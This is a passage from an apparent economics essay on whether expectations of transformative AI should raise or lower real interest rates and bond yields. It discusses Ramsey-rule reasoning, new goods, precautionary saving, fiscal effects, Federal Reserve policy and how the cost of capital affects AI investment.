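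Bets on smaller catastrophes don't have this problem, because survivors can collect. Chow and colleagues cite a study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, which found that share prices fell further for companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the Soviet missiles. Investors could apparently tell which cities were in more danger. They had a reason to try, because investors elsewhere would have survived a strike on one city and gained or lost money.

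The efficient market hypothesis is a reasonable starting point for judging whether bond prices reflect the chance of an AI boom, since a boom would make some traders rich and others poor. It works poorly for sudden extinction, because no traders would be left to gain or lose from their bets.

### New goods

The economist Philip Trammell argues that interest rates might not rise much even if every investor sees the boom coming. The Ramsey rule predicts high rates because an extra dollar is worth less to people who are already rich. But an extra dollar may not be worth much less to them if there are also many new things to buy.

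In a recorded talk, *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. More horses make its people happier only up to a limit, and no number of horses would give them what a middle-class American gets from medicine and technology. Raising that limit takes new kinds of products. A loaf twice the usual size doesn't count, because people could already buy two loaves. The slides *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) use the example of Nathan Rothschild, who died of an infection in 1836 despite his enormous wealth.

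Suppose people divide their spending *C* equally among *N* products, and get the same satisfaction from each. The value of an extra dollar then depends on spending per product, *C/N*. If spending and the number of products both double, an extra dollar is worth as much as before. In the report's notation, the interest rate becomes

r = ρ + (g − n)/σ,

where *n* is the growth rate of the product range. With ρ = 1% and σ = 0.5, an economy whose consumption grows by 2% a year and whose product range grows by 1% has a real rate of 3%, close to the thirty-year yield in late 2026. If consumption growth rises to 30% and the range still grows by 1%, the rate is 59%. For the rate to stay at 3%, the range has to grow by 29% a year, which would multiply it nearly thirteenfold in a decade.

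This can't be ruled out, because AI that speeds up research might invent products extremely fast. But the two growth rates have to match very closely. Even if the range of products grew by an astonishing 15% a year, the real rate would still be 31%.

Trammell thinks his own argument weakens, but doesn't defeat, the case that expecting transformative AI would raise interest rates. In the comments on a forum post called *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, he wrote that new goods had "significantly mitigated but not overturned" the tendency for extra money to matter less as people get richer. He expected most investors who foresaw an AI boom to think that money would matter less to them afterwards. If so, low rates are still evidence that investors don't foresee a boom, though nobody can calculate an exact probability from the yield.

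Someone else in that discussion suggested that AI might make it possible to buy a much longer life, which would be a strong reason to save. Trammell agreed that this could make extra money more valuable, depending on the treatment's price. This version of the objection is stronger because a single product could be enough, but it works only if the treatment stays expensive for people who have become many times richer.

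Trammell and Jones estimate that, after adjusting for prices, the marginal utility of spending hardly changed between 1940 and 2024, although consumption per person grew by roughly 2% a year. This fits the new-goods argument but isn't direct evidence for it. They calculate marginal utility from interest rates, using the Euler equation, so their figures can't also explain why interest rates were low.

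### Status and better goods

People might also go on valuing extra money because they care about keeping up with their neighbours, which economists call an external habit. In the extreme case that Chow and colleagues consider, satisfaction depends only on the difference between a household's consumption and the average. If a boom makes everyone richer by the same number of dollars, relative positions don't change and nobody has a reason to save less. Chow and colleagues accept this exception, but point out that growth will still raise rates if people care even partly about their own consumption for its own sake.

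The exception is narrower still, because it depends on how people compare themselves with others. Suppose they care about the ratio of their consumption to the average, so that being 10% ahead feels the same in a rich society as in a poor one. When everyone's consumption doubles, an extra $1,000 buys half as much relative standing. The value of an extra dollar then falls as fast as the economy grows, so the rule becomes r = ρ + g, and 30% growth gives a real rate of 31% even though people care only about status.

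The January 2025 Marginal Revolution post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* quotes a related objection from the writer Nicholas Decker. Economic growth can mean more goods or better ones. Decker argues that if AI made goods far better without changing their prices, a dollar would buy more satisfaction in the future, so people would save more and interest rates might fall as AI approached.

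Decker's conclusion doesn't follow if a better television is equivalent to more television. When quality doubles, each dollar buys twice as much, but people also already have twice as much. With σ = 1, these effects cancel and the value of a dollar doesn't change. With σ = 0.5 a dollar is worth half as much, and with σ = 2 it is worth 41% more. The conclusion therefore holds only if σ is high or the goods are new in Trammell's sense.

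The objection does expose a weakness in TIPS. The statisticians who compile the consumer price index try to count a better television at the same price as a price cut, but they may miss some of the improvement. The index then overstates inflation, TIPS pay out more than they should, and investors accept a lower yield on them. If true growth were 30% and the index missed ten points of it, with σ = 1 the TIPS yield would be 21% instead of 31%. Even with that huge error, the yield would be impossible to overlook.

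Unequal gains from AI and a rush into safe assets could put more downward pressure on yields, as in Caleb Maresca's model.

### Whether people would spend more before a catastrophe

New goods and status don't weaken the extinction half of the argument, but that half assumes people behave as the Euler equation predicts, and they may not. Suppose a household that can afford to spend $60,000 a year for fifty years learns that there is a 50% chance the world will end in five. With σ = 1, no impatience and a real interest rate of zero, its best plan is to spend about $109,000 a year for five years and, if it survives, about $54,500 a year after that. If all households tried to do this, real rates would have to rise enormously.

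But changing its plans helps the household only as much as spending 3% more every year under the old plan would. Many people would not rearrange their finances for that, particularly if they doubted the forecast or would have to borrow at a high rate. Few lenders make large loans for current spending and wait decades for repayment. Households can save less instead of borrowing, but the gain is still small, and a higher interest rate would make it smaller.

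The evidence on saving gives the theory some support. Chow and colleagues cite a US survey in which people who were pessimistic about how long they would live saved less, after allowing for income and attitudes to risk. In Sri Lanka, deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, and each extra year of life expectancy led to about 3% more years of education. These studies are about individuals who expect to die while other people live on. Some of them may save for their children, a motive that extinction would remove, so the studies could understate the effect of expecting extinction. On the other hand, a person with a diagnosis has much better reason to expect an early death than someone who has read arguments about AI.

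Studies of the Cold War examine something closer to a shared threat, but their evidence is inconclusive. The forum post says that people saved less if they thought nuclear war was more likely. The November 2023 paper reports that, in a 1990 survey of 431 Americans, such people saved more, and that the US saving rate also tended to be higher when public fear of war was greater. But across 19 rich countries in the 1980s, it finds that greater fear went with lower saving. Nuclear war would also probably leave survivors, who would benefit from their savings.

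Households that are slow to react would matter less if professional investors reliably moved bond prices for them. Investors could plausibly do this ahead of a boom, because they can profit from other people's inertia, but they can't profit that way from a sudden extinction. A low real rate is therefore evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth, but much weaker evidence that they think humanity is safe.

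## The case that AI could lower safe interest rates

Several economists argue that good news about AI could lower yields on safe bonds, even if investors fully believe it. Some of them were trying to explain Andrews and Farboodi's finding that Treasury yields mostly fell around the release of major AI models. Most of these explanations involve higher demand for safe bonds, but economists disagree about who would want more of them and why.

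### A race to own AI

If AI does most of the work people do now, the money now paid as wages will go to whoever owns the AI. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled how households would behave if they expected this. In his model, all households start with equal wealth and agree about when transformative AI is likely to arrive. When it arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI takes over all human labour.

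The total amount of labour stays the same, so households compete for a fixed prize. Each household's share of the AI labour is proportional to

(own capital / average capital)^λ,

measured at the moment AI arrives. If λ = 0, everyone gets the same share and there is no race. If λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour, and higher values favour the richest even more.

Capital therefore earns its ordinary profit and also gives its owner a chance of a bigger share of AI labour. Suppose a household owns $100,000 of capital, and the future wages at stake are worth $300,000 per household today. With λ = 1, buying another $1,000 of capital raises the household's share by 1%, which is worth $3,000 if AI arrives. If the chance of AI arriving in the coming year is 3%, the expected gain is $90, or 9% of the investment. A bond brings no share of AI labour, so people will hold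 one only if it pays about nine percentage points more than capital's ordinary return.

Every household would like to borrow and buy more capital, and none wants to lend. Since they are all alike, no loans take place, and the interest rate rises until nobody wants to borrow any more. Maresca calculated rates using two sets of forecasts, one from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting website Metaculus, which gave more weight to an early arrival:

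| λ | One-year rate (Cotra) | One-year rate (Metaculus) | Thirty-year rate (Cotra) | Thirty-year rate (Metaculus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no race) | 3.1% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 16.3% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 17.7% | 12.9% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 15.4% |

The race affects the one-year rate most. Expected growth alone hardly moves that rate, because AI probably won't arrive within the year.

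The exact figures are not believable. Households in the model start by saving about 80% of economic output, which Maresca himself calls extreme. Their saving also gives them no advantage over one another, because they all save the same amount and end up with the same share.

The fixed prize is a strong assumption too. If companies could build more AI workers whenever they wanted, it would matter less who owned capital when AI arrived. Maresca also leaves open whether the rich would get their larger share by buying it or by using political influence.

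More saving normally lowers interest rates, but in this model the two rise together because only capital counts in the race. If a household's share depended instead on all its wealth, including bonds, bonds would have to pay only as much as capital does. The return on capital falls as households accumulate more of it, so the same race would push the safe rate down.

### Workers who can only buy bonds

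Maresca's 2026 paper reaches the opposite result. According to the abstract that Marginal Revolution reproduced, the safe rate falls to near zero even though growth rises to 11%. The equity premium, the extra return shareholders expect over a safe bond, grows from 6% to more than 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity.

The lower growth rate doesn't explain the difference between the two papers. With σ = 1 and 1% impatience, the Ramsey rule gives a real rate of 12% when consumption grows by 11% a year.

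The result reverses because the two models differ in who can own capital. Every household can buy it in the 2025 model, but in the 2026 model some people live on their wages and have no access to risky investments. When they expect automation to destroy their incomes, they save what they can "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", in a passage quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. They can put their savings only in safe assets, so they accept lower and lower returns.

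The Ramsey rule still works in this model if it is applied to the people who buy bonds. If average consumption grows by 11% a year but bond buyers expect their own consumption to shrink by 1% a year, then with σ = 1 and 1% impatience they will lend at a real rate of zero. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that the wealthy matter most for asset prices, but in this model the wealthy hold shares and worried workers set the price of bonds.

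If workers will lend at close to zero and AI capital earns over 20% more, the owners of capital should want to borrow as much as they can, and that borrowing would push the safe rate back up. The rate can stay low only if something limits their borrowing, such as the risk of losing everything in a crash or lenders who refuse to lend them more. The more easily AI companies and their shareholders can borrow, the weaker the downward pressure on yields.

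It is also unclear how many people are in the position of Maresca's workers. In the United States almost anyone with savings can buy shares, and those without savings can't push yields down by buying bonds. The model best fits people who keep their savings in bank deposits or bonds out of caution or habit. There may be enough of them to hold yields down a little, particularly if pension funds invest cautiously on their behalf.

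Maresca doesn't think his later result overturns the earlier one. According to Blockworks, he wrote that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". If people expect automation, the safe rate could rise or fall, depending on whether workers who stand to lose their wages can buy a stake in what replaces them.

### Gains that go to people who save a lot

The extra savings could also come from owners of capital. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, argues that AI shifts income towards them, and that they save a larger share of their income than workers do. As the economy accumulates AI capital, savings become more plentiful and the interest rate falls.

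Suppose income worth 1% of GDP moves from households that save 5% of it to owners who save 40%. Total saving then rises by 0.35% of GDP. If AI companies wanted to invest an extra 2% of GDP, income worth nearly 6% of GDP would have to move this way to fund it. A shift that large would take time, and meanwhile the companies would have to compete with other borrowers.

Chow and colleagues expect rich people to respond to a coming boom by spending more now, whereas Caballero expects them to save most of their gains.

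Some historical evidence supports Caballero. The economists Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi found that the highest-earning 10% of Americans save a far larger share of their income than everyone else, and that the gap has grown. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, they consider this a key reason why interest rates stayed low. But economic growth was ordinary while the gap widened, so their findings don't show what the rich would do if they expected the economy to become ten times larger.

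In Caballero's model, the real interest rate rises before it falls. Investors first overvalue AI companies, which then invest heavily. The rate rises during this boom because capital owners postpone spending to pay for the investment. If the optimism lasts long enough, the economy ends up with so much AI capital, and so much saving by its owners, that the high level of investment can continue after share prices fall back. Caballero finds that workers then earn higher wages and the real rate is lower than it was at the start. If share prices fall too early, the economy returns to where it began.

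Short-term and long-term bond yields could therefore move in opposite directions. Suppose short-term real rates would have stayed at 2.5% without AI, but with the boom investors expect 4% for eight years and then 1.5% for the next 22. Ignoring the term premium, the five-year yield rises to 4% while the thirty-year yield falls to about 2.2%. This fits poorly with the evidence from AI releases, since Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on inflation-protected bonds fell most at short maturities when news about AI progress was good.

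### Safer government debt

Treasury yields may include compensation for the risk that the US government will default on its debt or let high inflation erode its value. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that AI reduces this risk because faster growth raises tax revenue a lot and spending only slightly. They use Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that if annual productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower over the next decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion on programmes such as Social Security.

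Tax revenue rises strongly as real incomes grow because people move into higher tax brackets. Medicare spending depends mainly on how many people turn 65. Social Security ties a person's first pension payment to wages but raises later payments only with inflation, so faster wage growth takes decades to affect spending fully.

Kung and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. An extra 0.5 points would raise it by $6.5 trillion, and the debt would reach about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%. They also think investors gain from uncertainty about AI, because tax revenue rises by a larger percentage than GDP.

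Their estimate of the effect on yields is much less certain. They say that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would lower nominal yields by about 70 basis points, but elsewhere in the article they give 101 for the same scenario. Even 70 seems too large. A bond never pays more than it promises, so better public finances can raise its price only by removing a discount that investors had applied for risk. If the effect is proportional, an extra half a point of growth would lower yields by 3.5 percentage points, and it is hard to believe that Treasury yields contain that much compensation for risk.

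The argument also applies better to ordinary Treasuries than to TIPS. Kung and colleagues attribute 39 of the 101 basis points to lower expected inflation, which shouldn't affect TIPS yields. They attribute another 44 to a lower term premium and 17 to investors paying more for the safety and convenience of Treasuries.

All of this is consistent with the Ramsey rule. Kung and colleagues assume that the underlying real interest rate eventually rises about as much as growth does, which roughly halves the gain in the value of the debt. In their account, Treasury yields still fall because the compensation for risk shrinks by more than the underlying rate rises. If they are right, Treasury yields could fall while the natural rate rises.

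Congress could easily undo the improvement in the government's finances. Kung and colleagues point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years. Growth from AI might also bring in less tax than ordinary growth. In a report covered by Fortune (2026), the Yale Budget Lab warns that revenue could fall if AI moves income from wages to profits, because governments generally tax capital more lightly than labour. Workers who lose their jobs to AI won't move into higher tax brackets. The more accurately Maresca's 2026 model describes AI's effect on wages, the less the government's finances are likely to improve.

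Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs that AI news makes Treasuries safer. Credit default swaps insure investors against a US default, so their price should fall if the risk of default does. They found no strong pattern in the price of five-year contracts around AI releases. This is some evidence against the theory, but a five-year contract doesn't cover the budget problems of the 2040s, and it pays nothing if the government lets inflation erode its debts instead of defaulting.

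### Saving in case AI takes your job

PIMCO, a large bond fund manager, argues that AI could lower the natural rate by making people save more because they fear losing their jobs. It contrasts AI with the technology of the late 1990s, which mostly made workers more productive and raised incomes widely.

The effect could be large in theory. Suppose each household has a 95% chance that its consumption grows by 6% next year and a 5% chance that it loses its job to AI and its consumption halves. Average consumption grows by 3.2%. With σ = 1 and 1% impatience, the real rate would be 4.2% if everyone were certain of that average growth, but 1.4% with the risk of job loss.

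However, a household with savings or unemployment benefits wouldn't have to halve its spending, and the risk might not last. If the risk lasted ten years, it would lower the thirty-year yield by about one percentage point instead of almost three.

PIMCO offers little evidence that households have saved more because they fear AI. Its footnotes cite the study by Andrews and Farboodi, the fiscal argument by Kung and colleagues, and the Federal Reserve's model for dividing up TIPS yields, but none of these shows that they have. PIMCO also mentions research linking the falling natural rate to workers' shrinking share of national income, but the source it gives is another of its own articles. PIMCO sells bond funds, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that AI is good for bonds.

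Using the Federal Reserve's model, PIMCO estimates that a falling term premium accounts for about half of the decline in long-term yields around AI releases. The term premium isn't part of the natural rate, so at most the other half supports PIMCO's claim.

In a simplified model, Andrews and Farboodi found that greater uncertainty about consumption explained very little of the decline. But their model treats the country as one household, so it can't capture a rise in the kind of fear PIMCO has in mind, each worker's fear of losing a job, unless the outlook for total consumption also becomes more uncertain.

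A worker who worries about losing their job to AI might do better to buy shares in AI companies than bonds, because those shares could soar if that happens. Precautionary saving lowers bond yields only if people put their savings in bonds. They might do so because they can't buy shares, don't think of shares as insurance, or fear that AI companies will fail too.

Andrews and Farboodi mention another possibility, which involves companies rather than savers. A company that expects much better technology soon may put off an investment it couldn't reverse, so good news about AI could reduce borrowing today. This may be true of some companies, but AI companies are raising enormous sums to build now, so it is unlikely to be the main effect.

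### Lower inflation and lower policy rates

Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in 2026, has argued that AI will allow lower interest rates for a different reason. In a December 2025 interview quoted by GlobeSt (2026), he called AI "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes". If companies can produce more at lower cost, prices should rise more slowly, and the Federal Reserve can set a lower policy rate. In *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, Krugman attributes the same argument to Stephen Miran, a Trump appointee to the Federal Reserve's board, and to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Krugman rejects their conclusion but accepts that AI could reduce production costs.

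This is mainly a claim about inflation, not the natural rate. Suppose the natural rate is 1.5% and expected inflation is 3%. A policy rate of 4.5% then neither stimulates nor slows the economy. If AI lowers expected inflation to 2%, the neutral policy rate falls to 3.5%, and the Federal Reserve has to cut by one percentage point to keep the real rate unchanged. Waiting would tighten policy unintentionally, which is the best argument for Warsh's position.

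But AI could also raise the natural rate to 2.5%, in which case the neutral policy rate would stay at 4.5%. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed blog, explains that a one-time improvement in what the economy can produce raises the natural rate temporarily, while permanently faster growth raises it permanently. By this reasoning, a bigger productivity boom of the kind Warsh expects should mean a higher natural rate. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr has drawn that conclusion.

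Commerzbank economists Weidensteiner and Balz (2026) write in *AI – New Economy 2.0?* that Warsh hopes to repeat the success of the 1990s, when information technology helped the economy grow quickly with low inflation. But estimates of the natural rate rose in the late 1990s, as PIMCO notes, so this precedent doesn't suggest that AI would lower the natural rate.

Timing is another difficulty, because data centres need electricians, turbines and chips now, while the productivity gains come later. In Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026), Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, compares two moments in the 1990s boom. In 1995 the gains were arriving before most people had noticed them, so supply grew faster than demand and interest rates could be lower. By 1999 people expected the boom to continue, and share prices reflected it. When people spend and invest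 in anticipation of a boom, demand grows faster than supply, and the central bank may need to raise rates.

AI companies are spending heavily and their prospects are constantly in the news, so 2026 looks more like 1999. In August, Horwich (2026) reported in the Minneapolis Fed article *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that data-centre investment was pushing rates up, although weaker housing investment was offsetting this for now. Lower inflation from AI was possible but not yet evident. Warsh accepts part of this reply. According to Blockworks, he said that AI investment would probably "increase measured prices" over the following year.

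AI could also justify lower policy rates by lowering the natural rate, though this case is much less optimistic than Warsh's. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, point out that automation can reduce workers' share of income, and workers spend most of what they earn. If total spending falls as a result, the economy may go into a slump even though it can produce more than before. The natural rate then falls, and the central bank has to cut rates to restore demand. If rates reach zero, it might be unable to cut them far enough.

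Warsh's argument can justify lower policy rates only temporarily unless the natural rate falls. He has promised to deliver the Federal Reserve's 2% inflation target. If the Fed succeeds, its policy rate will average roughly the natural rate plus 2% over the decades, however much AI lowers production costs.

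## The case that dearer capital would slow the buildout

If AI pushes real interest rates up, the higher rates could slow the construction that AI needs. In August 2026, real yields in several large economies were at their highest in more than a decade. Matt King of the research firm Satori Insights predicted that yields would keep rising "until they choke off the borrowing" that was driving them (Robertson, 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). Ashok Bhatia of the fund manager Neuberger thought US growth would start to suffer once real yields reached 3% to 4%. The thirty-year TIPS yield was in that range by early December.

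A real interest rate high enough to slow the whole economy might still have little effect on the AI buildout, because interest is a much larger part of the cost of some assets than of others.

### What it costs to use a chip or a power plant

Suppose a company borrows $10,000 to buy a chip, uses it for a year and sells it. At a real interest rate of 4%, it owes $10,400. If the chip has lost 25% of its value, the company gets $7,500 for it, so a year's use has cost $2,900. Economists call this the user cost:

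user cost = price × (r + depreciation).

If the interest rate rises from 4% to 6%, the annual cost of using the chip rises 7%, to $3,100. A power plant loses value much more slowly. If it loses 3% a year, the annual cost of using each $10,000 of it rises 29%, from $700 to $900. The plant's cost rises by a larger percentage because more than half of it is interest, while most of the chip's cost is lost value, which doesn't depend on the interest rate.

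| Asset | Value lost each year | Yearly cost per $10,000 at 4% | At 6% | Increase | Fall in the amount companies want |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 25% | $2,900 | $3,100 | 7% | 10% |
| Robot factory | 10% | $1,400 | $1,600 | 14% | 18% |
| Power plant | 3% | $700 | $900 | 29% | 31% |

The depreciation rates for the robot factory and the power plant are assumptions. The rate for chips matches Wachter and Wachter (2026). *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* assumes that AI equipment lasts about four years and uses a 7% depreciation rate for the economy's other capital.

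The last column uses their formula for how much capital a company wants. A company keeps adding equipment until the last unit earns only its user cost. Each extra unit earns less than the one before, so a higher user cost makes the company stop sooner. The amount it wants is

K* = z × (α / (r + δ))^(1/(1−α)),

where *z* is productivity, δ is depreciation and α is the share of income that goes to capital. With α at one-third, the exponent is 1.5, and a 10% rise in user cost lowers the desired amount by about 13%. The formula treats each asset as if it were the only kind of capital a company used, so the column is a rough guide.

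In this formula, *r* is the company's whole cost of capital, including the risk premium. Wachter and Wachter set it at 15% for AI. A rise of two percentage points then increases the user cost of AI equipment only from 40% to 42% of its price, and companies want 7% less equipment.

Slow construction makes power plants even more sensitive to interest rates, because the owner pays interest for years before the plant earns anything. If a plant takes five years to build and the spending is spread evenly, a rise in the interest rate from 4% to 6% increases its yearly cost by about 35%, compared with 29% if it could be built immediately.

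An AI company needs both chips and power, so it cares about their combined cost. Suppose 60% of its investment goes on chips and 40% on power and buildings that lose 3% of their value a year. The two-point rise in rates then makes the combination 10% more expensive to use. Power and buildings make up only about 14% of the yearly cost at the lower rate, so the company could probably afford to pay much more for electricity rather than leave its chips idle. Higher rates are more likely to slow the buildout if power companies have to commit years before any AI company promises to buy the electricity. They would also matter more if AI's growth came to depend on robots and factories instead of chips.

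### The Ramsey rule in reverse

These examples take the interest rate as given, but for the whole economy it depends on how much people are willing to save. The Ramsey rule gives a way to estimate this. If new capital earns a return *R* after depreciation, and savers receive all of it, then households will accept consumption growth of about

g = σ(R − ρ).

If capital returns 20% a year and savers discount the future at 1% a year, they accept consumption growth of 19% a year when their elasticity of intertemporal substitution (σ) is 1, and 9.5% when it is 0.5.

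| σ | Return of 10% | Return of 20% | Return of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 9.5% | 19.5% |
| 1 | 9% | 19% | 39% |
| 2 | 18% | 38% | 78% |

In an economy whose only income is the 20 units a year earned by its 100 units of capital, households with σ = 0.5 consume 10.5 units and invest 9.5, so capital and consumption both grow by 9.5% a year. With σ = 1, they consume 1 unit and invest 19. With σ = 2, they would like their consumption to grow by 38% a year, which they could not sustain because capital would grow by only 20% a year even if they consumed nothing.

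A low σ strengthens the signal from interest rates and also tightens the constraint on growth. With σ = 0.5, the Ramsey rule links 30% growth to a real rate of 61%, so people would save enough for 30% growth only if new capital earned 61%. At a 20% return, they would choose slower growth even if they were certain that AI would work. Anyone who relies on a low σ to argue that bond yields rule out explosive growth should also doubt that households would save enough to fund it.

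This illustration leaves out several things that matter a lot in practice, including how much households were consuming beforehand. Suppose the households in the example had been consuming 16 of their 20 units before they learned of the 20% return. With σ = 0.5, they would cut their consumption by a third, and it would take nearly five years to recover. With σ = 1, they would cut it by 94%, and it would take about 16 years to recover. People with rent to pay and children to feed will not do this, so in the early years they would probably save less than the rule implies, and the interest rate would have to rise to ration what they did save.

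That may not delay growth for long. If the households kept consuming 16 units a year and invested everything above that, their capital would roughly double in ten years. It would reach the level of the σ = 0.5 path less than two years late, because the return on the capital they built would fund more and more of their investment. This depends on the return staying at 20%.

### Where else the money could come from

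A single country can also borrow abroad. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper for a growth model built by the research group Epoch AI, puts world saving at about 27% of world output, or roughly $30 trillion a year. The $755 billion that Wachter and Wachter expect the five largest AI builders to invest in 2026 is about 2.5% of that. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors around the world will supply as much capital as AI companies want at a fixed return. This is a reasonable approximation while the sums are this small, but it would be a poor one if AI investment grew tenfold, because the world as a whole cannot borrow from elsewhere.

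Concentrated ownership could loosen or tighten the constraint. In Caballero's model, workers spend all their wages, so the people who own capital must finance the whole boom. They value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys, so they will postpone more spending than the Ramsey rule implies. But they can cut only their own consumption. If they receive 40% of national income and save 40% of what they receive, they consume 24% of national income, and halving that would free only 12% of national income for investment.

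Companies with large profits can build without borrowing. The interest rate should still matter to them, because their shareholders could have put the money in bonds. But a chief executive who is convinced that AI will succeed can ignore this forgone return more easily than a bank's refusal to lend.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could pay for itself in this way. They define "breakaway" as the point at which the owners of machines and AI save enough from their own income to maintain existing equipment and pay for further automation. Until then, automation also depends on workers' savings, which it may be destroying by lowering their wages.

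Suppose national income is 100, of which workers receive 60 and save 5%, while owners receive 40 and save 40%. Workers then save 3 and owners save 16. If automation needs investment of 18, the owners cannot pay for it alone. But if AI moves 10 units of income from workers to owners, the owners save 20 and no longer need the workers' savings. They could still pay for the investment if total income fell slightly. Edhan and Hellman prove a similar result, that more automation can help to finance itself even when it reduces output.

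Their model assumes that each group saves a fixed share of its income, whatever the interest rate. This is the opposite extreme from the Ramsey rule, in which saving depends entirely on the return and on impatience. If people save mostly out of habit, higher rates will increase saving only a little, and the constraint will loosen mainly as income shifts to people who save a larger share of it.

The safe rate can also be high when people are saving heavily, as in Maresca's race for wealth.

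### Why a few points of interest may not matter

The main argument against the claim that more expensive capital would slow the buildout is that AI could earn far more than it costs to finance. Suppose the $10,000 chip brings in $4,500 a year and loses $2,500 of its value. That leaves $2,000, a return of 20%. If the company's cost of capital rises from 4% to 6%, the chip is slightly less profitable, but the company still buys it. The rise stops only projects that would have earned between 4% and 6%.

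Wachter and Wachter's figures suggest that higher productivity could affect AI investment far more than a higher cost of capital. They calculate that investment of about $2.45 trillion by the five companies between 2024 and 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector has jumped by a factor of about 2.7. In their formula, that jump also multiplies the amount of AI capital that companies want by 2.7, whereas a two-point rise in the cost of capital reduces it by 7%. The cost of capital would have to rise from 15% to about 52% to cancel the increase.

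Small changes in expectations can also outweigh changes in the rate. A 4% chance of another jump of the same size in the coming year raises the amount of capital companies want by about 6%, nearly enough to offset a two-point rise in the rate. A 50% chance raises it by 78%.

However, Wachter and Wachter infer the jump in productivity from what companies are spending. Their estimate shows what managers would have to believe for the spending to make sense, and managers may be wrong. If revenue disappoints, many projects that were expected to earn 20% will turn out to earn 5%, and a two-point rise in the interest rate could then decide whether companies keep building. The rate is therefore likely to matter most when confidence is already falling.

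### Who gives up investment first

When AI companies borrow more, the interest rate rises and other borrowers invest less, which economists call crowding out. Suppose that each one-point rise in the real rate draws out $200 billion of extra saving, makes other borrowers cut their investment by $300 billion, and makes AI companies cut theirs by $20 billion. If AI companies want to invest an extra $520 billion, the rate rises by one point. They then invest an extra $500 billion, of which $300 billion is money that others would have invested.

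The numbers are invented, but other borrowers probably are more sensitive to interest rates than AI companies. A house that loses 2% of its value a year costs a third more to use when the rate rises from 4% to 6%, and its owner can't expect a 20% return. Building fewer houses also frees electricians and materials for data centres. But power plants are sensitive to rates too, and AI companies need them to be built.

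AI companies can't crowd out other investment indefinitely. Wachter and Wachter project total private fixed investment in the United States at about $5.5 trillion for 2026. If AI companies wanted a large part of that, they would first displace the projects that are easiest to postpone, and each further trillion would require a bigger rise in the interest rate than the last. Eventually the money would have to come from consumption or from abroad.

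Shortages of equipment could slow construction more than interest rates do. Suppose strong demand raises the price of the chip from $10,000 to $12,500 while its yearly earnings stay at $4,500. It now earns 36% of its price and loses 25% of its value a year, so the return falls from 20% to 11%. That nine-point drop is larger than any plausible rise in the real rate in the next few years. Liberty Street Economics reported in May 2026 that AI demand had already pushed memory-chip prices up substantially. Companies then spend more but get less equipment for their money, even if interest rates don't change.

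The cost of capital could also rise without much change in TIPS yields. Wachter and Wachter estimate that, in an economy made up entirely of AI, further AI booms could raise the safe rate by about half a percentage point and the equity premium by about three points. AI shares would pay off most in a boom, when investors were already rich and needed the money least, so they would want a higher average return for holding them. If AI stays at 8% of output, as in the most cautious scenario, the safe rate rises by about 0.2 points and the equity premium hardly changes.

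Even adding both increases from the extreme case to the 15% cost of capital would reduce companies' demand for AI equipment by only about 12%. But most of the extra cost would be in the risk premium, so someone who watched only TIPS yields would underestimate how much the buildout would slow.

### Models that choose saving and AI investment together

The calculations so far take either the interest rate or the return on capital as given. Growth models can determine saving, investment and returns together. Epoch AI's GATE model, released in March 2025, is the most detailed attempt to do this for AI. Each year, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, research on hardware and software, and ordinary capital. The planner aims to make a typical household as well off as possible over its whole future. More computing power lets AI do more tasks, which increases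 output and leaves more to invest the next year.

GATE includes the reluctance to postpone consumption that drives the Ramsey rule. Its standard settings are equivalent to σ = 0.69 and 5% impatience. The model also makes fast construction expensive. Adding 10% to the stock of ordinary capital in a year raises the cost of the new capital by 5%, and doubling the stock raises it by 50%. The extra cost rises even more steeply for computing equipment.

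Even so, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the planner's best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is about 65 times what the five largest AI builders spent that year. The potential payoff is so large because the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do all that work.

Much of the money for the buildout comes from other investment. Epoch AI reports in its announcement of the *GATE* model (2025) that the planner moves resources from ordinary capital to chip factories and data centres well before AI produces much. By a rough calculation from GATE's figures, just replacing the ordinary capital that wears out each year takes about 27% of world output, which is all of the world's saving. To invest another 24% of output in AI without letting that capital run down, people would have to cut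 their consumption by about a third.

World output then grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call far too aggressive. In a more cautious version of the model, the planner undervalues research and sees a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. This lowers initial AI investment to about 15% of world output. If displaced workers also can't move to other jobs, growth reaches 12% by the time AI can do 40% of tasks.

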